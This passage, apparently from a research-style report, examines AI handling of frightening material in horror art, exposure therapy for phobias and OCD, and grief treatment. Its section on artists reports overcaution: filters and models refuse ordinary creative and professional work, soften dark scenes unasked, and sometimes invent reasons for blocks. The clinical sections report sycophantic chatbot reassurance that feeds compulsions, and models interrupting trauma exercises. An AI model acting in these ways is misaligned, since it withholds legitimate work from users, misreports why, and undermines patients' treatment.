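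A later paper by Scrivner, Andersen and colleagues, *The Psychological Benefits of Scary Play in Three Types of Horror Fans* (2022), describes what different fans say they get out of being scared. "Adrenaline junkies" reported enjoying the experience itself. "White knucklers" reported less immediate pleasure but said they learned something about themselves. "Dark copers", who use horror to deal with anxiety and a frightening world, reported both enjoyment and learning about themselves. The same types appeared in a second study, which supports the claim that fans differ, but the evidence for the benefits is still self-reported. Nobody knows whether horror reduces dark copers' anxiety in the long run or only makes them feel better for an evening.

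Several of the actors who scare visitors at Dystopia gave similar accounts in interviews published by Aarhus University. They recalled disliking horror before they joined, then becoming more interested in it and less afraid. This fits the practice idea, but the actors also saw how each scare worked, and anyone who hated the job had presumably left before the interviews.

A proper test would randomly assign people to watch horror or something else for several months, then compare their anxiety. None of these studies did that. Even the lab's 2025 study of fear and inflammation was a cohort study, which follows people without assigning them to anything. The lab's Aarhus University page still lists the effect of recreational fear on health as an open question. There is good evidence that many people enjoy fear they have chosen, but much weaker evidence that it makes them healthier. Artists don't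 need to show a health benefit to justify frightening work, just as people don't need to prove that comedy is good for them before reading it.

### People who regret the scare

Horror does upset some people for longer than they wanted. Martin describes an analysis of 530 papers by students about their experiences with horror films. About 46 percent reported disturbed sleep and 75 percent reported anxiety. Some became uneasy around clowns or television sets, and others avoided camping or swimming in lakes. They mentioned *Poltergeist* and *Jaws* most often. Students probably wrote about films that had stayed with them, so these figures do not measure the risk from an ordinary film. But they do show that the effects can outlast the film, and viewers may not have foreseen them.

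Martin also finds that men and boys tend to enjoy horror more than women and girls do, and that people with low empathy and low fearfulness tend to enjoy it more than others. He cautions that the studies are small and use very different films, which makes them hard to compare. A model can't use this research to predict from a user's sex or personality whether they will enjoy a particular scene.

Most horror artists would accept all of this. They don't want to frighten people who have come for something else, and a horror novel usually has a cover that keeps those people away. Their argument is about people who ask to be frightened. A reader who requests a ghost story is treated fairly when the story has a ghost in it, but someone who asks for a bedtime story for a four-year-old has reason to complain about the same ghost.

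### What artists say about AI tools

*I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (2025), a University of Chicago study of Reddit posts, contains the largest collection of such complaints. Gao, Chen and colleagues gathered 1,123 relevant posts and closely analysed a random sample of 130, along with their 3,839 comments. The posts concerned six tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Midjourney. Users of all six complained that moderation ignored the creative context, and horror was among the genres they often saw flagged. One user pointed out that a medieval story will probably contain fighting and can still be a good story. Others had lost scenes they considered "perfectly acceptable on network TV".

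Some blocks had nothing to do with the content of the art. An image tool refused a request for a "headshot", apparently because the word can also mean a gunshot to the head. One user described using up their message allowance by rewriting a message ten times to find the words that triggered the filter. When users asked a model why something had been blocked, it sometimes made up a reason, because a filter, not the model, had blocked it.

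Users also complained that the tools often made their writing plain or positive, even when the request broke no rule. Gao and colleagues attribute this mainly to training that steers models towards widely accepted opinions, rather than to moderation. If they are right, the novelist would still get a killing scene without the horror even if a company switched off every filter.

The sample leans towards complaints, partly because Gao and colleagues searched Reddit for words such as "censor", "ban", "filter" and "refuse", which satisfied users have little reason to use. Even so, users of three of the six tools praised the moderation for stopping malicious requests, and one was glad that deepfake pornography had not existed when they were a teenager.

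Complaints on company forums add detail, though each is one person's account. In *AI assistant user guidelines make it unusable in my work* (2024), a thread on Adobe's forum, a writer and artist of horror and science-fiction comics wanted outlines and summaries of scripts sent by other writers, but the AI assistant would not work with scripts as violent as an R-rated film. A lawyer in the same thread couldn't get help with a brief in a criminal case. Both users only wanted help reading violent material that already existed.

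The OpenAI forum post *Violation of content usage guidelines* describes content warnings on a bar shootout in a space western and on a dark comic version of "Little Red Riding Hood" in which the girl and her grandmother plan to eat the wolf. *Changes in ChatGPT's Content Generation Capabilities* reports that ChatGPT, after a year of helping with a medieval fantasy novel, would no longer write the battles. Neither writer wanted anything unusual for their genre. However, both posts concern older models, and nobody can check what the writers typed.

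### The tornado and the butterflies

In *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025), Taylor, DeVrio and a team based at Carnegie Mellon University gave 13 queer artists access to GPT-4 and the image model DALL-E 3 for five weeks in early 2024 and held weekly workshops with them. The group included poets, painters, sculptors and a performance artist. The artists sent 2,092 requests for images, and DALL-E 3's moderation rejected 401 of them, or 19 percent. This rate doesn't reflect normal use, because many of the artists were trying to break the models, and they often repeated a prompt to see whether it would get through.

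Many of the blocks concerned sex or criticism of the police, but the artists also found that the models made work more cheerful where no filter was involved. One recalled that DALL-E 3 kept adding butterflies to a picture of a tornado. They took this as a message that "you have to have hope", and felt that they could not get a picture of destruction alone. Another could not get anything ugly or disturbing from DALL-E 3 and told the group, "I want something that's haunting." Two artists who used GPT-4 to help with letters found that it made the letters more positive. One had deliberately written a letter that was not very warm, and GPT-4's edit was much warmer.

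The butterflies are a good example of softening because they change what the tornado means without removing it. But the example rests on one artist's recollection, and the researchers stored the prompts but not the images, so nobody can count how many tornadoes came with butterflies. The cause is also unclear. One participant blamed too many cheerful landscape paintings in the training data, and DALL-E 3's default "vivid" style, which the researchers had left on, might have contributed. Still, several artists working in different forms described the same tendency towards pleasant content, both to one another and to the researchers.

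Some of them liked the polish when it suited the task. A crochet artist used DALL-E 3 for reference pictures of minotaurs and clowns, and others had GPT-4 edit their cover letters. A clean, friendly style is useful in a job application but becomes a problem when the model uses it to portray a disaster.

This complicates one of the remedies that Gao and colleagues propose. When a system may be wrong to block something, they suggest that it hide the content behind a mask, add a warning or generate a modified version. A mask or a warning leaves the scene intact, but a modified version may be what the tornado artist complained about. Gao and colleagues cite research in which users preferred a diverted answer to a flat refusal, and that may hold for most tasks. But a softened draft can waste more of a horror writer's time than a refusal, because the writer may spend an afternoon trying to repair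 a scene that the model keeps making safe.

### Refusals that made writers think

Some writers, in some situations, are no worse off when an AI refuses their request. In *Beyond Compliance*, Qin, Fan and Zhu (2026) asked 22 creative writers to bring ordinary requests from their own work, such as continuing a story or turning ideas into an outline, to a chatbot based on GPT-4o that had been instructed to refuse them all. The chatbot explained what an AI can't do, argued that the writer would miss something by relying on AI, and suggested three other activities, such as visiting a café to observe people. Each writer read at least 18 refusals, in tones that ranged from romantic to insulting.

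Some of the refusals led writers to reconsider their approach. One, who had planned just to edit whatever the AI produced, decided to look first for real experiences that would make the story more realistic. Another, who was writing about a real religion, realised that the AI might mislead them into writing a story readers would dislike. Others were just annoyed, especially when they already knew what they wanted. One said that a refusal at the beginning, when ideas are still unclear, might make them give up. Most wanted a refusal to come with an explanation and an alternative, which is more than the generic notices in the Reddit posts included.

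The study by Qin and colleagues is weak support for refusing dark material. They chose harmless requests on purpose, and the commercial model they used had filters that excluded violent content. The chatbot's stated reason for refusing was that writers should do the work themselves, whereas refusing a murder scene implies that they shouldn't write it at all. The writers also knew that refusals were coming and discussed them with a researcher, so they had more reason to reflect than someone with a deadline. Following the study's example, a model that won't write part of a scene could explain why and suggest where the writer might find what the scene needs.

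### Artists who want no AI at all

Some artists would be happy for the model to refuse everyone. In *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023), an interview study of Reddit moderators, a moderator of r/WritingPrompts, a large fiction-writing community, said that anyone who used AI there would be banned. Taylor and colleagues describe the background to this hostility. AI companies trained their models on artists' work without asking, and businesses now use the models to replace artists, which was a major issue in the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike. Some artists have fought back with Nightshade, a program that alters images to damage models trained on them. Fan-fiction writers organised a marathon of sexually explicit stories to spoil the text companies were collecting.

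Others object to image generators and use them anyway. One workshop participant, a textile artist, wrote an apologetic letter to an artist whose work the models were trained on, admitting that the generators made it much easier to show ideas to clients. For artists who fear being replaced, the butterflies are a minor problem and may even be a comfort, because a model that could paint a desolate tornado would be a more serious competitor.

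## The clinicians' case: how exposure therapy uses fear

Unlike horror readers, who want to be frightened, patients in exposure therapy want to stop being afraid. They agree to feel fear during treatment because avoiding it has started to control their lives. Clinicians therefore judge a frightening script by what the patient learns from it. A script can fail by being too mild to teach the patient anything or so hard that the patient gives up.

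### From assessment to repetition

Treatment begins with finding out what the person fears and what they do to keep the fear away. A mother with OCD, for example, may have unwanted thoughts of harming her child. Nearly everyone has thoughts like this at times, and the sight of a knife can set one off, according to *Management of obsessive-compulsive disorder in adults* (Abramowitz, Abramovitch and colleagues, 2026). Most people dismiss the thought as noise, but the mother takes it as a sign that she is violent, so she hides the knives and asks her husband whether she is dangerous. His answer calms her for an hour, which makes her likely to ask again, and she never finds out what would have happened if she hadn't asked. The rituals also bring the thought back, just as a person who keeps checking the locks keeps thinking about burglars.

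The clinician also has to rule out any wish to act on the thought.

Treatment for OCD usually takes 12 to 20 sessions. In the first few, the clinician explains the disorder and why facing the fear should help. They then list the situations she avoids, and she gives each one a SUDS rating for the distress she expects. The list, sorted by rating, is the exposure hierarchy. They start with something she can manage, such as writing the word "knife", and may end with her chopping vegetables while the child plays nearby.

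In each exercise she stays in the situation, lets the fear come, and holds back the ritual that would normally relieve it. Holding back the ritual is the "response prevention" in exposure and response prevention (ERP), the standard psychological treatment for OCD. Afterwards she and the clinician compare what she expected with what happened. She repeats the exercise, often at home, before moving on to a harder one. The clinician may also coach her husband to stop answering the question.

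Imaginal exposure helps with fears that nobody can recreate in real life. The mother can't test today whether she will become a murderer in ten years, but she can listen to a recording in which she does. The therapist who asks an AI model for a script wants one for this kind of recording. A version in which the mother puts the knife down and hugs the child would not expose her to what she fears.

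### A hierarchy for a fear of spiders

Phobias are simpler, because the patient can usually face the thing they fear. The example below is for an imaginary woman so afraid of spiders that she no longer goes into her garden shed. Before treatment starts, she rates her fear of each step on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Step | Exercise | Expected SUDS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read a detailed description of a house spider | 15 |
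| 2 | Look at a drawing of one | 20 |
| 3 | Look at close-up photographs for five minutes | 30 |
| 4 | Watch a video of a spider running | 40 |
| 5 | Stand a metre from a live spider in a closed jar | 50 |
| 6 | Hold the closed jar | 60 |
| 7 | Sit with her hand beside an open tub with the spider in it | 70 |
| 8 | Catch the spider with a glass and a card | 80 |
| 9 | Let it walk over her gloved hand | 90 |
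| 10 | Let it walk over her bare hand | 95 |

At step 7, the therapist asks what she thinks will happen. She says there is an 80 percent chance that the spider will climb out and run up her arm, and that she will faint. Her fear rating starts at 70 and jumps to 85 when the spider moves. She wants to pull her sleeves down and ask whether this kind bites. The therapist asks her to do neither, because both would be safety behaviours, things people do to prevent a feared outcome or feel protected from it. The spider climbs partway up the side and slides back. After half an hour her rating is 40 and she has not fainted. Next time they use a larger spider, and then move the tub to her kitchen.

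An AI model could provide the material for the first four steps and write the whole plan. But if the plan stopped at step 6, the woman would learn only that spiders are safe behind glass, and she would still have no reason to go into the shed.

### Habituation and inhibitory learning

Clinicians agree more about these steps than about why they work. In 1986 the psychologists Edna Foa and Michael Kozak proposed that people hold a fear in memory as a network, which links the feared thing to their reactions and to a meaning such as "spiders are dangerous". In their account, exposure has to activate the network and then add information that doesn't fit it. They expected fear to rise at the start of a session, fall as the session went on, and start lower the next time, a decline known as habituation. Therapists who follow this account usually keep the patient in the situation until the distress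 has dropped a good deal.

Michelle Craske and her colleagues later offered a different explanation, called inhibitory learning. In their view, the old memory survives treatment. When the catastrophe a patient predicts does not come, the patient forms a new memory that competes with the old one. The bigger the gap between the prediction and the outcome, which they call expectancy violation, the stronger the new memory should be.

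Foa and Kozak would call the session with the open tub a success mainly because the woman's rating fell from 85 to 40. Craske would point instead to the woman having given an 80 percent chance to something that did not happen. On her account, the session could have worked even if the rating had stayed at 85. Craske and her colleagues cited studies in which the drop in fear during a session poorly predicted how patients did later.

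Inhibitory learning also explains why fear can return. If the woman has met spiders only in the therapist's office, the old memory may still trigger fear when she opens the shed door. Therapists therefore vary the place and the spider. Abramowitz and colleagues say the newer theory broadens the older one, and they acknowledge that nobody fully understands how ERP works. Neither theory gives a therapist, or a chatbot, a reason to stop an exercise just because the distress rating is high.

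### How reassurance gets in the way

Suppose the mother is halfway through her recording when she asks a chatbot whether she is dangerous. It replies that people with OCD are horrified by such thoughts and do not act on them. The reply is kind, and a therapist might have told her much the same in the first session. But she was listening to the recording to find out whether she could leave the question open. When the evening passes without disaster, she can credit the chatbot's answer, and she still has not tested her prediction that she could not bear the doubt. The relief also makes her more likely to ask again tomorrow.

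The trouble with reassurance comes more from its timing and repetition than from the information in it. An OCD therapist writing in *ChatOCD*, an article from the American psychiatric hospital group Sheppard Pratt, explains early in treatment that intrusive thoughts are common. The therapist may later tell a client who keeps asking, "you're absolutely a terrible person. What else is new?" The joke works because the client knows the therapist says it with affection. The same sentence from a chatbot to a stranger could be cruel, or dangerous if the stranger has suicidal thoughts.

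In several of the studies reviewed by Abramowitz and colleagues, patients who resisted their rituals more consistently tended to do better, both at the end of treatment and later. This fits the theory, although patients with milder OCD may find their rituals easier to resist.

### How well it works and how many people leave

Researchers usually report the benefit as Hedges' *g*, the difference between the average treated patient and the average comparison patient, measured in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 1 means the average treated patient ends up better off than about 84 percent of the comparison group.

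*Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Mental Disorders in Adults* (2025) combined 375 trials with 32,968 patients. The effect size (*g*) was above 1 for specific phobias and PTSD, and between 0.5 and 1 for OCD, panic disorder and social anxiety. These figures are for cognitive behavioural therapy as a whole, which often includes exposure but can include much else. Many of the trials, especially in anxiety disorders, compared treatment only with a waiting list, which makes the treatment look more effective.

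Abramowitz and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 30 studies and 1,793 patients in which ERP's effect size (*g*) was 0.97 against placebo conditions and 0.37 against active treatments such as stress management. The second comparison is more demanding because patients in the active treatments also had a therapist's attention. It suggests that facing the fear adds some benefit, but less than the placebo comparison implies. Many of the trials also have a high risk of bias, and researchers who appear to favour ERP have reported much larger benefits than those who do not.

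For phobias, direct contact with the feared object or situation seems to work better at first than imagination or virtual reality. In *Psychological approaches in the treatment of specific phobias*, a meta-analysis of 33 trials, patients who had direct contact did better at the end of treatment, but the difference had gone by follow-up. According to *Support on four paws*, a therapist can sometimes treat a specific phobia in a single session, though courses of several sessions did slightly better in the meta-analysis.

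Some people cannot face exposure therapy, and about 20 percent of patients with OCD do not respond to ERP. *Dropout rates in exposure with response prevention for obsessive-compulsive disorder* reports that 14.7 percent of patients who start ERP drop out. Including those who refuse to begin raises the figure to 18.7 percent, but only two studies counted refusals. *Cognitive–Behavioral Treatment of Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder* cites dropout rates of 19.1 percent for ERP and 11.4 percent for cognitive therapy, which works on the beliefs behind the fear. Other meta-analyses, including the one that produced the 14.7 percent figure, found no reliable difference in dropout between the treatments. Across trials of cognitive behavioural therapy for adults, 8 percent of patients dropped out of treatment for specific phobias and 24 percent dropped out of treatment for PTSD.

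These numbers show that a substantial minority of patients find exposure too much or get nothing from it, even with a trained person in the room who can slow the pace. They don't support the idea that it drives large numbers of patients away.

### Therapists who avoid exposure

Most people who could benefit from exposure therapy never get it. *Determinants of Exposure Therapy Implementation in Clinical Practice*, a systematic review, cites a survey in which only 37 percent of clinicians in community mental health services said they routinely used it for anxiety. In other research, 76 percent of young people treated for anxiety outside specialist clinics were never introduced to it. *Support on four paws* gives German data showing that fewer than half of behavioural treatments for anxiety disorders, and fewer than 30 percent of those for OCD, included exposure. *Enhancing Therapist Training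 in the Delivery of Exposure Therapy* cites the lowest estimate, from a study in which as few as 7 percent of patients with an anxiety disorder reported receiving it.

Lack of training explains part of this, since only 12 to 28 percent of therapists report having had any. But most trained therapists still seldom use exposure. *Exposure to exposure*, a plan for a training study, lists therapists' worries that patients will get worse or leave, that someone will sue, and that they themselves will not be able to stand watching. The same paper describes serious consequences as "incredibly rare". According to *When Attempts to Help Backfire*, research with children has generally not supported the fear that exposure damages the relationship with the therapist. Two trials found no more drop-out from exposure-based treatment than from the alternatives.

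Therapists who do use exposure often weaken it. *Clinician Maladaptive Anxious Avoidance in the Context of Implementation of Evidence-Based Interventions* reports that, besides ending exercises early, anxious therapists are more likely to coach the patient in deep breathing and muscle relaxation. AI models also interrupted trauma exercises in the simulations by Suhas and colleagues.

In *Examining Community Clinicians Use of Imaginal Exposure with Childhood Anxiety Disorders*, more than half of the therapists surveyed said they often or always used imaginal exposure in place of the real situation. Only 15.1 percent often or always left the office to do exposure. A child who is afraid of dogs may therefore spend the session imagining one even when there are real dogs nearby. A model that writes excellent imaginal exposure scripts could make this more common by giving therapists a good reason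 to stay in the office.

Clinicians also dilute or avoid exposure more for some subjects than for others. Among clinicians treating children with OCD, 83 percent said they would often or always use ERP for contamination fears, but only 64 percent would for taboo thoughts, according to *Clinician-reported barriers to using exposure with response prevention*. The mother's obsession is a taboo thought, so a human therapist is less likely to offer her ERP. An AI filter is also likely to block a script like hers.

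This evidence weakens the argument that a person with a phobia should leave exposure to professionals, because a professional may not offer it. It does not show that a chatbot would do better. Two studies found that therapists used exposure more successfully when their training addressed their own anxiety about it.

### Therapeutic friction

An artist can argue that readers who ask for a ghost story should get one. The clinicians' case is more complicated, because a patient may ask for exactly the thing that keeps the disorder going. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, published in September 2026 by Zaboski, Sugino and King at Yale, defines therapeutic friction as the discomfort, delay and uncertainty that a patient needs for corrective learning.

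Friction is a property of the patient's surroundings. The mother can be willing to resist her rituals and able to tolerate some doubt, but still learn nothing if something answers her questions as soon as she asks them. How much friction she meets depends on how quickly an answer comes, how completely it settles the doubt, how closely it fits her particular fear, how hard it is to get, and how often she can get one before the source refuses.

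Zaboski and colleagues suggest three ways a chatbot could reduce friction. One is by offering an exaggerated form of reassurance, which they compare to the oversized painted beak that herring gull chicks peck harder than a parent's real one. When a woman asks her husband whether she is dangerous, he hesitates and can only say what he knows. A chatbot answers fluently, and she can rephrase the question until the reply fits her doubt exactly.

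Another route is sycophancy, the tendency of models trained on human ratings to agree with the user. For example, a man might ask whether he could have caught HIV from a door handle. The model goes through some unlikely ways it might happen, then reassures him. This response treats the door handle as a reasonable thing to worry about, whereas a skilled therapist would try to set up an experience that contradicted the fear.

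The remaining route is accommodation, the clinical term for relatives joining in a patient's rituals. Relatives get tired of this, argue, or agree to stop as part of the treatment. A chatbot can join in indefinitely, and the therapist can't meet with it as they can with the family.

All of this is a hypothesis. Zaboski and colleagues acknowledge that no study has tested whether reassurance from an AI weakens what patients learn from exposure. They argue that chatbots resemble accommodating relatives, and that such relatives are associated with worse symptoms and a weaker response to treatment. They also accept that a person who answered instantly and endlessly would do the same damage, and that a product update can change how a chatbot responds from one month to the next.

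They propose tests that could prove them wrong. One experiment would vary how fast, certain and specific the reassurance is, while keeping its source the same, to check whether those properties affect learning. Another would check whether how often patients use AI predicts treatment results better than what they use it for. If it did, the case for asking about purpose would be weaker.

So far the closest evidence comes from people's own accounts. *Reassurance Robots* (Barkhuff, 2026) analysed 100 posts about AI from a Reddit forum on OCD. In 31 of them, people described using AI in their compulsions, by asking for reassurance, confessing things or having it make decisions for them. One person had only moved their questions from friends to ChatGPT, but thought the friends saw this as improvement. Another said that reassurance from AI always got them out of a spiral. The chatbots were also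 inconsistent, with one poster reporting that ChatGPT had stopped answering reassurance questions and another that AI had encouraged their compulsions.

The posts show that some people recognise their behaviour as a compulsion and still find it hard to stop. Barkhuff coded the posts alone and did not choose them at random, so they can't show how common any of this is or whether AI made anyone's OCD worse.

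Zaboski and colleagues point out that an environment that never answers isn't ideal either, and that a clinician has to judge how much friction is right. Their argument gives a model a reason to decline the mother's tenth request for comfort, but not the frightening script her therapist asked for. Many safeguards would instead lead the model to comfort her and refuse the script.

### Hierarchies written by GPT-5

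Writing a hierarchy takes time and experience, so researchers have tested whether a model can draft one. The most thorough test was on body dysmorphic disorder, in which people are preoccupied with flaws in their appearance that others barely notice or cannot see. They may check mirrors for hours or refuse to go out without make-up. Exposure might mean going to a shop without it.

In *AI-Generated Exposure Hierarchies for Body Dysmorphic Disorder*, Jonathan, Jaroszewski and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to write ten-step hierarchies for 72 simulated patients. The cases varied by age, gender, body part of concern, level of detail in the description, and insight (how far the patient recognises that the belief about their appearance is wrong). GPT-5 got one prompt per case, with no examples or follow-up. It produced complete hierarchies for 69 cases and partial ones for the other three.

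Specialists also wrote hierarchies for 18 of the cases. Three other experts then rated all 90 hierarchies without knowing a model was involved, because the researchers had told them the work came from trainees. GPT-5's average scores ranged from 4.39 to 4.90 out of 5 and were about the same as the specialists' for relevance, specificity, safety and overall quality. The specialists scored slightly higher for covering the full range of difficulty (4.54 against 4.39).

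After the experts learned that an AI had produced some of the work, they tried to pick it out from matched pairs. They were right 17 times out of 54, while guessing would average 27. Most of the shortfall came from one expert, who was right once in 18 tries. None of the three did clearly better than chance.

The high scores are less informative than they look. At least 95 percent of the ratings on every measure were a 4 or a 5, so the scale could hardly separate good work from excellent work. The experts were also not asked to rate whether the difficulty suited the patient, though this was the main subject of their written comments. Of the 43 comments, 14 called exercises too hard and 16 called them too easy. One hierarchy for a 15-year-old who was fully convinced that the flaw was real included an hour at a large social event in bright light without make-up. Another, for a patient with good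 insight, began with just five seconds of looking in a mirror.

Jonathan and colleagues emphasise that 13 of the 14 "too hard" comments were about GPT-5's work. But GPT-5 wrote 80 percent of the hierarchies, so it would have drawn about 11 of those comments even if the experts had found its work no harder than the specialists'. The experts complained about difficulty at least once in 35 percent of GPT-5's hierarchies and 22 percent of the specialists', a gap that could easily be chance. This is at most weak evidence that the model judges difficulty worse than a human.

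The result on insight is firmer. GPT-5's hierarchies and the specialists' both got lower safety scores when the patient had no insight, and the drop was nearly the same. A patient who is certain that her nose is hideous may regard the exercise as pointless humiliation. About a third of people with body dysmorphic disorder hold their beliefs with delusional conviction, compared with 2 percent of people with OCD, and suicidal thoughts are more common among those without insight.

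An earlier study by the same group, led by Emily Bernstein, tested hierarchies that GPT-4 wrote for OCD. Experts found them acceptable and about as safe as the human ones, but rated the human ones clearly higher on appropriateness, specificity and usefulness. They also identified the AI's work between 67 and 94 percent of the time. A better model may explain why the later study's results differed, but that study also used another disorder, other cases and other raters. Hierarchies for body dysmorphic disorder draw on a fairly small set of situations, such as mirrors, photographs and parties, whereas OCD can involve almost anything.

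No patient used any of these plans. The two studies show that a model can turn a good clinical description into a plausible plan for a clinician to correct. Someone using a chatbot without a clinician would have to write that description themselves, and people who lack insight into their condition are the least able to do that accurately.

### Chatbots that write or act out the scene

Two small studies involved real users with social anxiety. For *Explore LLM-enabled Tools to Facilitate Imaginal Exposure Exercises for Social Anxiety*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built ImaginalExpoBot with help from five therapists. The user picks one of eight situations, such as a party or a job interview. The chatbot asks about the room, the sounds and smells, the other people and the user's thoughts. It then writes a script in the present tense ("You step into...") and turns it into a recording for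 the user to play repeatedly.

Nineteen people aged 18 to 23 used it over two weeks and completed 88 exercises, most often about parties. One said it helped them meet a new roommate, because they knew they would otherwise imagine the worst. Another did well in an interview because they "knew what to do beforehand". This is a real benefit, but it sounds more like rehearsal than exposure. Someone who can only face an interview after rehearsing it may still be afraid of the next one.

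The researchers report that the scripts kept anxiety within a "window of tolerance", a level that is uncomfortable but bearable. Their evidence is mainly a therapist's expectation that a small spike in anxiety would stay in a beneficial range, and they did not report users' distress during the exercises. They also excluded anyone with severe symptoms, and the average user scored about 20 out of 68 on a social anxiety scale, on the border between no anxiety and mild anxiety. The study therefore doesn't show how the tool would affect the people who most need exposure.

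The therapists had advised the team to use everyday detail and to avoid catastrophic outcomes. This makes sense for someone whose fear of parties is out of proportion to what happens at them. It would be poor advice for the mother, because she fears the catastrophe itself. A model cannot apply to every anxiety disorder the same rule about how dark a script should be.

In *VChatter*, Zhang, Tsang and Peng (2024) had GPT-4 play both the therapist and the people the user feared. Ten people with high social anxiety completed six scenes over six days, from ordering in a café to a game of Truth or Dare with two characters. Their average score on a social anxiety scale fell from 57.9 to 52.2. The study had no comparison group, so some of the drop may have come from taking part, from the attention, or from having signed up when their anxiety was worse than usual.

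In VChatter, the researchers also told the model to use gentle words even when it played someone irritable, because people surveyed beforehand wanted outgoing, gentle characters. One user found ordering in the virtual restaurant friendlier than in a real one. Gentle characters may help a very anxious person start, but practising with them doesn't test the prediction that a waiter will be rude and that this will be unbearable. The virtual therapist also advised one user to think of strangers as robots. The user liked the tip, but many exposure therapists would call it a safety behaviour, because it works by pretending that the people the user fears are something else.

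### Virtual reality and generated images

Virtual reality has much better evidence behind it than chatbots do. *Innovative virtual reality exposure therapy for anxiety and posttraumatic stress disorder* (Chang, Arifin and colleagues, 2026) combined 26 randomised trials covering 1,649 patients. Relative to the comparison groups, phobia symptoms fell by 0.98 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.61. Patients' willingness to approach what they feared rose by 0.62, which is arguably the best sign that treatment has worked. Two of the trials, one on heights and one on spiders, used an automated program with no therapist.

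These trials show that fear provoked by virtual scenes can treat real fears. Designers generally build the scenes in advance and set the order of difficulty, so they know which spider a patient will see and how far away it will be. The trials therefore do not show that a generative model can produce such scenes.

An image generator could tailor the scene to the patient, for example by putting a spider on their own pillow. Sezgin and McKay (2024), in *Behavioral health and generative AI*, propose using generated images and scenarios for gradual exposure, with a clinician in control, but they offer no results from patients. They also suggest generating calming pictures to distract patients from distress, which may be useful elsewhere in therapy but would defeat an exposure exercise. A generator that softens frightening scenes, for example by adding butterflies to a tornado, might well make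 the spider too cute to provoke fear.

Exposure without a human therapist can work, at least for phobias. *Effectiveness of digital interventions for eight mental disorders* (2025), which covered 168 trials, found the largest benefit for specific phobias (*g* = 1.18). That benefit remained when only the better trials were counted, but the benefit for OCD did not. *Unguided Computer-Assisted Self-Help Interventions Without Human Contact in Patients With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* found that about twice as many people dropped out of the programs as dropped out of the comparison groups, though the difference was smaller and uncertain in the four studies that used exposure and response prevention. Most such programs follow a fixed course, so a chatbot that improvises could do better or worse.

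### What clinicians praise and complain about

Therapists who have tried these tools mostly like what they write. One of the five who worked on ImaginalExpoBot said a script "brought me right into that scenario". Another liked that it covered all five senses and the emotions. The OCD therapist at Sheppard Pratt recommends asking AI for creative exposure ideas, imaginal scripts and printable logs, and sees it as a way to help clients between sessions.

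Their complaints are mostly about what the tools miss. One therapist said that ImaginalExpoBot did not "dig deeper" into the history behind a fear. The experts who rated GPT-5's hierarchies said that exercises with mirrors and selfies were missing, and one objected to "too many allowances" for safety behaviours, such as going outside in the usual make-up. The Sheppard Pratt therapist finds AI weakest on harm, sexual thoughts and identity, where it tends to assure people that their thoughts are normal because it treats them as if they didn't have OCD.

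That therapist also asked an AI to list its own limits in OCD treatment and published an edited version. According to the list, AI cannot recognise when someone is using exposure as self-punishment or just enduring it to get it over with. A plausible list from a chatbot isn't evidence, but a specialist found it insightful. These limits matter because a request for a harsher script is not always a good sign, since a person who demands the worst scene on the first night may be brave or may be using exposure as another ritual.

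Zaboski and colleagues suggest asking how the person knows when to stop. Someone who drafts a hierarchy, takes it to the therapist and begins step 1 has finished a task, but someone who revises it for the fifteenth time until it feels "just right" is seeking reassurance, even though the content is therapeutic. They also suggest asking whether the doubt is still there afterwards, whether the person could eventually manage without the AI, and whether the use follows a plan agreed with the clinician. Nobody has yet tested whether these questions reliably identify reassurance-seeking.

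Patients can also give the model a standing instruction. The Sheppard Pratt article includes one, suggested by ChatGPT, in which users tell the model they have OCD and ask it not to offer reassurance, certainty or probability estimates. Zaboski and colleagues consider this worth trying but warn that models follow such instructions imperfectly and that a distressed person can open a new chat. Some patients may also start repeatedly checking that the instruction still works.

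## Grief treatment and simulations of the dead

Exposure therapy works on fears that turn out to be mistaken or bearable. A woman who fears she will faint near a spider finds that she doesn't, and a mother who fears she will pick up a knife finds that she doesn't do it. A widower has no such fear to disprove, because his wife is dead. Some grief therapists still use painful exercises to help people take in a death and live with it, but most mourners don't need them.

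### When grief becomes a disorder

For most people, grief stays mild or eases over time without treatment. *Testing the Efficacy of a Web-Based Intervention for Loss and Bereavement* describes a trial of an online programme for bereaved older people. After four months, grief had eased for 63 percent of the people assigned to the programme and 62 percent of the comparison group. Someone who asked only the programme's users would have credited it with improvement that was happening anyway.

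Prolonged grief disorder is intense, disabling grief that lasts much longer than is usual in the person's culture. People who have it struggle to accept the death, yearn for the dead person, find life meaningless and have trouble taking up new activities. Clinicians must wait at least 6 to 12 months after the death to diagnose it, depending on the diagnostic manual. *Feasibility, acceptability and potential effects of internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy* (2026) estimates that it affects up to 10 percent of people bereaved by natural causes and up to half of those bereaved by suicide, homicide or accident.

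The diagnosis is fairly new, and critics worry that it turns mourning into an illness. Psychiatric News' *Prolonged Grief Disorder* reports that clinicians can reliably distinguish the disorder from typical grief and from depression, and that it responds to a therapy designed for it. By this standard, a widower who cries every evening three weeks after the funeral is not ill. If he asks for help with a letter to his late wife, a model that urges him to get treatment treats ordinary grief as a disorder.

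### Retelling the death

Katherine Shear, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, and her colleagues developed a treatment for prolonged grief that takes 16 roughly weekly sessions. They used to call it complicated grief treatment, after an older name for the disorder. In the first three sessions, the therapist takes a history, explains the disorder, has the patient start a daily record of their grief and asks about their hopes for the future. The patient brings a friend or relative to the third session, because many people with prolonged grief have worn out their friends and family or stopped trusting them.

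The first of the two most painful exercises, a form of imaginal exposure, starts in session 4. The patient closes their eyes, returns to the moment they learned of the death and tells the story aloud from there for ten minutes. The therapist records the story and asks for a SUDS distress rating before it starts and at intervals during it.

The Center for Prolonged Grief's *Practice-Focused Training in Prolonged Grief Disorder Therapy* (2022), a course for therapists at Columbia, tells them not to offer comfort or try to relieve the pain during those ten minutes. They can ask for a rating, gently ask the patient to go on, or say that the patient is doing well. Therapist and patient then spend ten minutes discussing what the patient noticed. Afterwards the patient takes a few minutes to put the story aside, with a grounding exercise if necessary, and plans something enjoyable for the same day.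 Shear's therapists save grounding for the end, whereas the AI models tested by Suhas and colleagues tried to calm patients in the middle of trauma exercises.

The patient listens to the recording at home every day, and the therapist phones on the first day. They repeat the exercise over three to six sessions. If the distress stays high, the therapist slows the pace or looks for an obstacle, such as guilt about surviving.

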